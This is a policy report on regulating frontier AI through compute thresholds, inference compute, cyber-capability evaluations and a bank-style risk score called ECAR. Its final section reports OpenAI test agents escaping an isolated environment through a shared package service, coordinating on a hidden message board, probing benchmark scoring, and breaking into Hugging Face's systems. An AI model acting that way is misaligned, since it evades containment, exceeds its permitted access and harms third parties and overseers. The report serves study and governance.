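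Developers also now do more to improve models after pre-training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, can greatly improve particular skills with comparatively little extra compute. That compute counts towards the EU total because the Act includes work to enhance a model before deployment. Inference compute used to answer customers' requests does not count, although it can make the same model more capable.

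These changes are a reason to lower the threshold, but Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's from 10^25 to 10^26. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the compute used to train the largest models would rise from the EU's threshold to California's in about a year and a half.

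The disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long, because a regulator that wants early warning of new abilities should raise it as the leading models use more compute, while one that wants to control a particular dangerous ability should lower it as less compute is needed to produce that ability.

The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency when reviewing the 10^26 threshold, but they could only raise it. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the same number and would have required Congress to approve any change, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A threshold that needs congressional approval to change would probably go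 out of date quickly.

### Replacing the number with a weighted score

A study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying high-impact capabilities from a varied set of benchmarks. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores which best captures differences among models. In simplified form, each benchmark receives a weight, and a model's rating is the weighted sum of its scores. A regulator could then compare that rating with those of the most advanced models.

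This would deal with much of the drift, because an efficient or distilled model would be rated on its capabilities. But it would be harder to run than a compute threshold. Suppose the weights for reasoning, coding and science are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. A model that scores 80, 70 and 60 has a rating of 71.5, just above a threshold of 70. If the regulator adds newer models to the analysis and the weights become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the same model's rating falls to 69, below the threshold.

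A regulator could freeze the weights for a year, but other problems would remain. The rating isn't available until after training, and a provider that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to make its model do badly on the tests. The weights also reflect how models differ, which may have little to do with how dangerous they are. A model with average overall ability and exceptional skill in virology could get an unremarkable rating.

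The EU could add reach to such a score. A recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows thresholds to reflect the number of users a model may affect. But in a weighted sum, a low value on one factor can offset a high value on another. With equal weights and a threshold of 50, a model rated 90 for capability and 5 for reach would score 47.5 and fall below the threshold, while one rated 30 for capability and 80 for reach would score 55 and exceed it. That is a poor result if the first model can help to make a biological weapon. Separate triggers, any one of which is enough for a model to qualify, avoid this problem.

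Counting users is feasible but involves many more companies than counting compute. Röttger and colleagues propose that every company offering a model above a certain scale report monthly how many people make more than a set number of requests. Regulators would add up the reports for each model, including those from companies that host another company's model. A business that connects a model to its own app would also have to report, because it might appear to the model's host as one user while serving thousands of people.

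They expect hundreds of companies to report, and they expect reach to become relevant to systemic risk only when a model has millions of users, far above the Act's figure of 10,000 businesses. They count only people who use a model directly, so their measure would miss a model that controls a power grid but has only a handful of users. They leave open whether the Act permits compulsory reporting. If it does, they suggest collecting figures for several months before setting the threshold, because there is little public information on how many people use each model.

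## The same model with more computing power

A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but two users of the same model can use very different amounts of compute to run it. Using more on a single task gives the model time to reason, try things and correct its mistakes, so it can solve harder problems. Running more copies on separate tasks completes more work at the same level of skill. More compute per task increases expected harm mostly by making each attempt more likely to succeed, while running more copies increases it by allowing more attempts.

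Running more copies of a model and giving each copy more compute both use the same chips. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a company can use the chips that trained a frontier model to run a huge number of copies of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts that number in the millions. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, the company can run only 1% as many tasks at once. An ability that depends on heavy inference compute should therefore spread more slowly at first than one the model acquired in training.

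### Longer reasoning, repeated sampling and many agents

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much a model can gain from extra thinking time. A revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) puts the finished program's rating at 3,055, roughly the level of a top professional, when it played the first move its network suggested. When it searched through possible moves, running the same network thousands of times, its rating rose to 5,185.

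Language models use extra time by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, or by repeating a cycle of acting, checking the result and trying again. A long attempt eventually exceeds the amount of text a model can handle at once, so the software around it replaces the older text with a summary and the model continues from there.

Repeated sampling means making several separate attempts at the same problem, as in Meta's hacking tests, which allow ten tries at each challenge. This helps most when someone can recognise the right answer. An attacker can run malicious code to see if it works, but a novice can't easily tell which of 20 laboratory protocols is correct.

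*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares one long attempt with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. Switching to ten attempts raised the share of problems solved at least once from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts. Hard problems that need many connected steps seem to benefit more from longer reasoning than from fresh starts.

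Many agents can also work in parallel. This amounts to more thinking when they divide up one problem, and to more copies of the model when each has its own target. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel did both, since it covered many potential issues in one body of code.

### An attack on a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has an unusually clear test of what models can achieve in longer attempts. The test uses a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, including mapping the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar software operates. AISI groups the steps into nine milestones and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

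The model works alone with a standard set of hacking tools and can read and write up to 100 million tokens in total. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* bases one of its safeguard triggers on this network.

| Model | Released | Average steps with 100 million tokens | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
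| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | About 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |

The figures for the two Claude models come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The average for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder, and its number of complete attacks comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would therefore have recorded no complete attacks by Mythos Preview, the same result as for much weaker models.

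Progress along the 32 steps is roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps. A model that went from 10 steps on 10 million tokens to 16 on 100 million would, on that trend, need a billion to reach 22. The trend doesn't hold forever. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast five models were improving as they approached 100 million tokens. Three were still gaining, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stalled at a low level, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high one.

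That newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. But it was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial site, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* added results for two models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5.

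Newer models have since nearly reached the maximum score on some tests of this kind. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a different evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every network attack simulation, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra failed to break into fully hardened targets.

The Last Ones is also easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It has no defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has a way in, and makes no claim about well-defended ones.

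### Why a score needs a budget

AISI also estimates "time horizons" for shorter cyber tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also looks faster at the higher budget, where the trend among models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper.

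A fixed token budget understates what a model can do on long tasks, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI finds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person about a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the most relevant to serious attacks.

A developer could therefore place a model below a capability threshold simply by ending the test too early, without intending to mislead. Outsiders would often struggle to notice. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources of benchmark results gave no token limit. They recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets. The high end is relevant to a state or a well-funded criminal group, and the low end to someone with a few hundred dollars.

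Some tests don't need a high token limit. Raising the limit on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, from 16,000 tokens to 10 million improved scores by only 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 points. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it can with code, and less where feedback is missing or slow. If that is right, a test with a low token limit is more likely to understate cyber risk than the risk from bad medical advice.

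Higher spending doesn't explain most of the recent progress, though. Redwood Research found that the length of task AI systems could complete doubled about every three months under both strict and generous cost limits. One weakness of the method is that models may succeed mostly on tasks that happen to be cheap. Even so, newer models clearly do more with any given budget, and evaluators have to hold the budget constant to measure that improvement.

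### Can running a model for longer replace training?

Better algorithms and distillation already weaken training compute as a legal test, and Ord argues that inference compute weakens it further. Ord offers a rule of thumb, in which one order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference compute

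A model trained with 10^24 operations falls below both the EU's and California's thresholds. If someone runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule gives 24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8, so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations, well above both thresholds. That much compute would be far too expensive for everyday requests, but an attacker might need it for only a handful of tasks.

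A regulator can't easily fix this by adding inference compute to the total, because inference compute depends on how each person uses the model. Ord describes the current rules as regulating dangerous objects, and a combined threshold would have to regulate dangerous uses as well. One compromise is a second, lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, but that would make the rule more complicated and its boundary less clear.

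In the original essay, Ord wrote of inference scaling "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds. In the revised version, he says only that it complicates them, and adds that thresholds may still be worth keeping because the most capable models will probably still be those that use a lot of compute.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested the argument against benchmark data. Leading models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,000 tokens to score 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Those trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The paper reports that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, a factor of 25. This is higher than the token counts imply but almost exactly matches Ord's rule.

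The two writers therefore agree on the exchange rate and differ mainly over how far it applies. Ruiloba Portilla found that in every period studied, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training did better at every token budget. In one comparison, a larger model gained about five times as much as a smaller one from each extra token on a difficult scientific coding test, though on some easier tests the smaller model gained as much or more.

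This makes Ord's jump from 10^24 to 10^27 look optimistic for an attacker, especially on the long, hard tasks that regulators worry about most. But the point at which extra tokens stop helping has generally risen over time, so the gap could narrow. Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute whose proposed treaty relies on training-compute thresholds, though anyone can check the benchmark figures.

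Ord also considers inference compute that a company uses during training. A model thinks for a long time to produce good answers, the company trains a new model to give those answers quickly, and the process repeats. AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. If the method works for language models, a company could make its internal models much more capable before outsiders learned of it. Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for this exist, including cheap inference, but found no direct evidence that companies are doing it.

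### Improvements from outside the model

Inference compute is one of several ways to get more out of a model without improving the model itself. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these "non-model gains". Most of the team work at Google DeepMind. They describe three kinds:

- **Inference gain** comes from more computing power. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
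- **Systems gain** comes from tools, software or specialised fine-tuning. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw.
- **Asset gain** comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or unpublished research on pathogens.

These gains are hard to test for in advance. A developer can try larger computing budgets and has some basis for predicting the results, but it can't try every piece of software its customers will write. Once someone publishes a good design, others can copy it for free. Asset gains are even harder to anticipate, although only the few organisations that hold such assets can produce them.

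Goemans and colleagues also discuss effects that appear only when many people and companies use AI, which testing a single copy would not reveal. If most users rely on one model, a small flaw can cause the same error everywhere at once. If agents trade with each other in financial markets, one agent's mistake can set off a chain of others.

One objection is that the base model still limits what all these additions can achieve. Most of the striking demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. On AISI's network, Mythos Preview could finish an attack on which Sonnet 4.5 had stalled early with the same 100 million tokens. Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model remains important, but argue that gains from outside the model let ordinary users do more, so more people can do damage even if the best available performance stays the same.

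Both points are sound. The base model's limit matters most for attacks that only a frontier model could carry out. For fraud or attacks on small firms, the number of people who can get adequate performance matters more, and that number can grow even when there is no new model for a regulator to examine.

### Limiting inference compute

If some of the risk comes from how people run a model, regulators could try to control that as well. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) classifies 20 mechanisms for doing so. Monitoring mechanisms record what a system is doing, verification mechanisms help outsiders trust those records, and enforcement mechanisms restrict the system.

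| Type | Deployable now | Near-term (2 to 3 years) | Needs research (5 to 10 years) | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Providers already count the tokens in each request, partly because they charge for them. They can also limit how fast a customer uses a model, restrict an agent's tools and suspend an account. Measuring the energy each request uses is the least developed monitoring mechanism. The two verification mechanisms that need research are mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer and certificates from the hardware that ran the model.

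Ansari gives 15 "deployable" ratings, each meaning that a major provider already uses the underlying technology. The rating doesn't require evidence that the technology would work as regulation. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings, agreed with five and was one step more cautious about the other two.

Ansari also considered who might try to evade each mechanism. The ratings hold for a cooperative provider whose users have low or medium skill, and none of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a powerful state running the model itself. The table suggests this is because the strongest methods for proving to an outsider that a company has restricted its customers are years away. Companies can already impose such restrictions, but a regulator would mostly have to take their word for it.

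Customers can also spread their work across many accounts, or run a downloaded model on their own hardware. Cloud companies could look for unusual surges in inference compute, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse will always stand out from ordinary heavy use. They see more promise in looking for surges alongside other warning signs, such as suspicious content from an unverified customer, though privacy law could make this difficult.

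### Why a fixed cap ages

Any fixed limit on inference would also become less restrictive over time. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year.

Suppose a regulator allows unvetted customers to spend $1,000 a month on cyber tasks. According to AISI, a 100-million-token attempt on its simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, so a customer could afford 11 attempts a month. If the cost of the same performance fell 13-fold a year, the same limit would allow 152 attempts a month after one year and nearly 2,000 after two. If each attempt had a 1% chance of breaching a target, the chance of at least one success in a month would rise from about 10% to 78% after the first year.

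A cap on the number of operations would become outdated more slowly, because part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips. It would still become outdated, since newer models can do the same work with fewer operations. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on AISI's shorter cyber tasks five months after Opus 4.5 was released. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

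Companies are buying more compute at the same time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If the share used to run models stayed constant and costs fell 13-fold, the company could do about 52 times as much work of a given difficulty each year. A cap on each task would not limit that total.

A regulator could tighten a cap on a schedule but would have to guess the rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another. Ruiloba Portilla's median for a broad index of AI performance is 73-fold a year. It would be better to repeat a fixed set of dangerous tasks every few months and base the cap on the cheapest successful run, with a separate limit for each type of task.

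## Effective Compute-at-Risk, a score modelled on bank regulation

Most of the rules described so far treat training compute, autonomy and reach as separate triggers. In July 2026, the researcher Mehta proposed multiplying them into a single score, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), for models that AI companies use internally. Companies can start using a model internally long before the public hears of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

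Mehta took the idea from banking. A bank multiplies the value of each asset by a risk weight and must hold capital (funds that can absorb losses) equal to at least a set share of the total, as the Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explains. The Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* sets that share at 8%, so a $100 million loan requires $4 million of capital if its risk weight is 50% and $12 million if it is 150%.

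In Mehta's version, training compute takes the place of the asset, and autonomy and reach act as the risk weights:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's training compute, A is its autonomy and R is its reach. Autonomy depends on the tools the model can use, whether it remembers earlier work and how long it can work alone. A and R run from 0 to 1. The most autonomous system in the industry has an A of 1, and the most widely deployed has an R of 1. A higher score puts a model in a higher tier, with stricter controls.

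### The example of Model X

Mehta illustrates the score with a hypothetical Model X, which an AI company uses as a research agent. Training it took 3 × 10^26 operations. It has many tools and a lasting memory and can carry out long tasks, but it can't deploy code by itself, so Mehta sets its autonomy at 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it can write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's live products, so Mehta sets its reach at 0.15, higher than for a sealed test environment.

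3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

The top tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so on these figures Model X falls short of it. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent's tools can do, and an assessor can't be sure of either factor. Mehta puts autonomy between 0.55 and 0.85 and reach between 0.10 and 0.25, then bases the controls on the upper ends:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25

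That puts Model X in the top tier. Secrecy raises the score because an assessor who knows less has to use wider ranges, and only the top of each range counts. Bank regulators apply a harsher version of this principle to securitisations, which are investments backed by a pool of loans or similar assets. If a bank can't use any of the approved methods to assess a securitisation, the Basel Committee assigns the investment a risk weight of 1,250%. At the minimum capital ratio of 8%, the bank must then hold capital equal to the investment's full value.

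The company has a reason to disclose more, and it would gain more by documenting what its pipeline feeds into than by describing the agent's tools. If the pipeline documentation proved that reach was 0.15, the score would fall to 3.8 × 10^25, even with autonomy still uncertain. If the description of the tools proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70 but reach remained uncertain, the score would be 5.25 × 10^25, still in the top tier.

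### Testing hours and robustness

One of ECAR's two companion measures, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the time red teams have spent attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Hours are weighted more heavily if the team is independent of the company and has deep access to the model.

| Testers of Model X | Hours worked | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
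| Company's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A top-tier model needs at least 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The company's own staff hours would have met that minimum alone if they had counted in full.

The weights give the company a reason to grant outside testers more access. The national institute could use the model only through an interface with a raised usage limit, so each of its hours counts as 0.4. With full access, each would count as 1. But the company could reach the floor without any outside testing if its own staff worked about 3,300 hours. A separate minimum for independent testing would prevent that.

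The other measure, the Alignment Robustness Score, reflects how stable a model's safe behaviour is across a standing set of tests. Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. It refuses consistently when testers send it fixed hostile prompts, but less reliably during long tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

With a top-tier ECAR and two results below the floor, Model X faces four controls:

- The company must isolate it from the network, except for an approved list of places where it may write.
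- It loses its access to the pipeline until an independent audit.
- The company may not give it more users or tools.
- Independent evaluators must test it before anyone reconsiders its tier.

The required evaluation also adds to the weighted hours. Either too little testing or poor robustness is enough to tighten the controls, so a company can't escape a high ECAR by testing less.

### Why a confined model scores close to zero

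Because the formula multiplies by reach, a well-confined model scores very low however capable it is, and a model with a reach of zero scores zero. Suppose a company trains a model with ten times as much compute as Model X, gives it the maximum autonomy of 1, and runs it in an isolated laboratory with a reach of 0.01. It scores 3 × 10^25, slightly less than Model X's 3.15 × 10^25.

The low score is reasonable only while the isolation holds, and it did not hold when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face.

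Mehta does propose a kind of floor, but it is meant to stop companies from understating their risk. Banks that assess risk with their own models have an incentive to make their assets look safe, so the Basel Committee doesn't let a bank's modelled total fall below 72.5% of the total under standard rules. In one of its examples, a bank's own models give risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standard rules give 140, so the bank must use 101.5. Mehta wants standard tables for A and R to do the same job. They would catch a company that claimed a reach of 0.01 when the table gave 0.15, but they wouldn't affect a model whose reach really was 0.01.

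Basel has a better tool for that, the leverage ratio, which isn't among the six mechanisms that Mehta adapts. It requires a bank's core capital to be at least 3% of its total exposures, however safe they appear. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum set of safeguards for every model above a certain amount of training compute, regardless of A and R. A regulator could also set a minimum value for reach, such as 0.1. The isolated model would then score 3 × 10^26, six times the top-tier threshold.

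### When other companies expand

Model X's score can fall without any change to Model X, because ECAR compares it with the industry's leaders. If reach is proportional to the number of people and systems affected, and the most widely deployed system doubles its audience, the upper estimate of Model X's reach halves to 0.125 and its score drops to 3.2 × 10^25. Model X then leaves the top tier, even though the same 400 researchers still use it and it can still write to the same pipeline.

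Bank regulators have dealt with this problem too. The largest American banks must hold extra capital based on a score for how badly their failure would disrupt the financial system. Banks and others who commented on the draft rule objected to measuring each bank against its peers, since a bank that cut its activity would gain nothing if the others cut theirs by the same percentage. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015) uses two scores. A relative score determines which banks need extra capital and sets a minimum for it. A second score uses a fixed scale, so a bank can predict the effect of its own decisions. Each bank must meet whichever requirement is higher.

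Later experience supports relative scoring, at least for banks. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) reports that from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the fixed scores of the eight largest banks rose by 18% in total, while their relative scores fell by 3%. The Federal Reserve attributed part of the gap to growth in the economy and the financial system, and called systemic risk "inherently a relative concept". It proposed cutting the fixed scale by a factor of 1.2 and then adjusting it each year for economic growth. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that by 1 December it was preparing to finalise its surcharge rules.

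This reasoning doesn't transfer well to AI. A larger economy can more easily absorb the failure of a bank that has stayed the same size, but a hospital network is no safer from an AI agent because another company's chatbot has gained users. Mehta would also tighten the rules for everyone when capabilities across the industry rise unusually fast. This could offset some of the fall in Model X's score, but only if capabilities surged while the other system was expanding. A relative scale is useful for deciding which models to inspect first, but a fixed scale with scheduled updates seems better for deciding how tightly to confine a particular model. A regulator could follow the Federal Reserve by calculating both and applying the stricter result.

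### What multiplication misses

The C in the formula leaves out inference compute. By Ord's rule of thumb, giving Model X 100 times as much compute per task could have the same effect as up to 25 times as much training compute, yet its ECAR would probably stay the same. Running thousands of copies wouldn't change C either, and would affect R only if the assessor counted the extra work. This omission is serious in a score for internal use, because the company controls the chips and can assign a large share of them to one project.

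Multiplication also lets low reach offset high capability, a weakness it shares with the weighted sums considered for the EU's rules. Halving a model's reach lowers its score as much as halving its training compute, even if the model could do severe damage through a single connection.

Terrorism analysts have argued about a similar formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which the US Department of Homeland Security used to decide how to protect infrastructure. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that it ignores correlations between the factors. These correlations can put risks in the wrong order, as Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, also point out. Two invented agents with the same training compute show how this could happen with ECAR:

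| | Autonomy | Reach | Average autonomy × average reach | True average of A × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 0.2 or 0.8, equally likely | Equal to its autonomy | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Agent Q | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

P is the greater risk on average, because it reaches further whenever it is highly autonomous. An assessor who multiplied the averages would rank Q higher. Mehta's rule of using upper estimates would rank the two correctly, since P would score 0.64. The rule wouldn't help with an agent that starts with a small, well-documented reach and uses its autonomy to extend it.

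Cox also warned that risks calculated this way don't add up correctly. The company could divide Model X's users into two groups of 200 and ask for a separate score for each. If each group had half the reach, each score would be 3.2 × 10^25, below the top tier, even though the same people would be using the same model. A regulator would need to combine all of a model's deployments before scoring it.

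Another objection is that attackers adapt, so Cox argued that defenders should work out how an attacker would respond to each possible defence. If deployments with lower ECAR scores get weaker security, a thief has reason to look for the lowest-scoring one that holds a copy of the weights. ECAR avoids one weakness of the terrorism formula, since it doesn't require anyone to guess the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox complained that nobody had shown the terrorism formula to work better than random choice, and nobody has yet compared ECAR with a simpler rule.

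### Gaming the inputs

Banks have shown how companies respond when a score determines their costs. Naylor, Corrias and Welz, in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, studied 70 of the world's largest banks between 2010 and 2022. Regulators scored these banks on their activity at the end of the year, so a bank could lower its score by briefly cutting back just before then. Banks just below a threshold for extra capital behaved like those above or far from one until the extra requirements took effect in 2016. After that, they cut back significantly more than the others. The scoring system accounted for nearly half of the year-end fall in privately traded derivatives, or about €30 trillion in face value.

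An AI company could similarly remove an agent's tools the week before an assessment and restore them afterwards. The Federal Reserve's 2026 proposal would discourage such temporary reductions by banks by using averages of daily or monthly figures for some of the inputs. For an AI agent, using the highest value during the period would be safer than using the average, because one day of broad access could be enough for a serious break-in.

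Relative scoring creates another weakness. Naylor and colleagues note that when regulators compare banks, a few banks' manoeuvres can change the requirements for all. Regulators at least compare each bank with the combined activity of about 75 banks, but ECAR measures reach against a single system at the top of the industry, so an error in that system's figures would distort every other score.

Mehta considers gaming the most important structural problem. Besides the standard tables, Mehta wants companies to publish both their own scores and the standard ones, so that outsiders can see any gap. Independent auditors would have the right to check how companies chose their values for A and R, with penalties for serious misreporting. The tables don't exist yet, and writing them will be difficult because two assessors can count a model's users and tools the same way and still disagree about whether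 write access to one important pipeline deserves a reach of 0.15 or 0.50.

### Mehta's defence of the analogy

The score is part of a larger plan to manage risks across the industry, much as bank regulators watch for dangers that no single bank can see. Companies would report dangerous abilities and security breaches to a government clearing house, which could notice, for example, that one jailbreak worked against two companies' models. The leading companies would face the strictest standards and have to prepare shutdown plans, like the "living wills" for winding up a failing bank.

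Mehta accepts that the comparison has limits. Auditors can check a bank's assets in its accounts, but nobody keeps accounts of capability. Investors and trading partners constantly reassess a bank's risk, and no market does this for an AI laboratory. Supervisors also have less time to think, because AI can change within weeks while credit cycles last for years. A central bank can lend to banks in a crisis, but there is no comparable rescue once a misaligned AI system has spread.

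A critic could reasonably say that ECAR therefore looks more precise than it is and could give false assurance. Mehta replies that the proposal shares the purpose of bank rules but not their details, and that its measures are a starting point for trials that may prove them wrong. Bank risk weights are imperfect too. Mehta thinks ECAR would still be useful because companies would have to write down an estimate, link it to specific controls and let outsiders review it.

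This is a good argument for disclosure. A regulator who learned that an internal agent could write to live products would know something important, even without a score that multiplied that access by training compute. It is a weaker argument for the tiers, because Mehta chose the thresholds for illustration. If the top tier had started at 7 × 10^25, Model X would have fallen below it even on the upper estimates. The paper reports no experiments, and Mehta leaves calibration to a pilot at one company and a series of simulated incidents.

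## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Mehta's ECAR score, which multiplies training compute by autonomy and reach, would have rated that model very low, because it was supposed to be able to affect almost nothing.

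The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must use a specified flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the setting a "highly isolated environment". The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through a service that OpenAI hosted internally. Many agents shared that service, which they used to get out of the environment.

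OpenAI tested its models without protections that customers' versions have, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists these protections as classifiers that catch dangerous requests, standing instructions that steer a model's behaviour, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI had also made the models less likely to refuse cyber tasks. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests.

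### From a note in May to an alarm in July

The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that the trouble began two months before the break-in.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another in the package service during training, then reached the internet through it | One team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
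| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Rebuilt it, closed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | Did not notice |
| 10–13 July | Entered Hugging Face with exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws | Did not notice |
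| 13–19 July | Took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI | Began investigating after an alert on 19 July |

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined records of about 1,300 agents' work. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use only with its safeguards in place.

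Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI's first statement had described them as looking for the test's answers, but within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task. However, they expected the scoring software to reject a string unless they had obtained it through the specified flaw, which was impossible for many tasks. OpenAI's version of the test never made that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully before the attack began.

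Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and messaging platform. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, cut off access on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July.

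### Capability, access, compute and containment

The agents were highly capable. They found previously unknown flaws in two companies' software and combined them into working attacks. The public had no access to the main model, and only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it.

OpenAI gave some agents far more inference compute for reasoning than its products allow, and agents with more of it were more likely to join the message board. Agents could also use the board to pool the computing power of separate runs.

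The number of agents also matters for containment. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with 100 agents and 86% with 20,000. Once one agent had posted a route on the board, the others didn't need to find their own.

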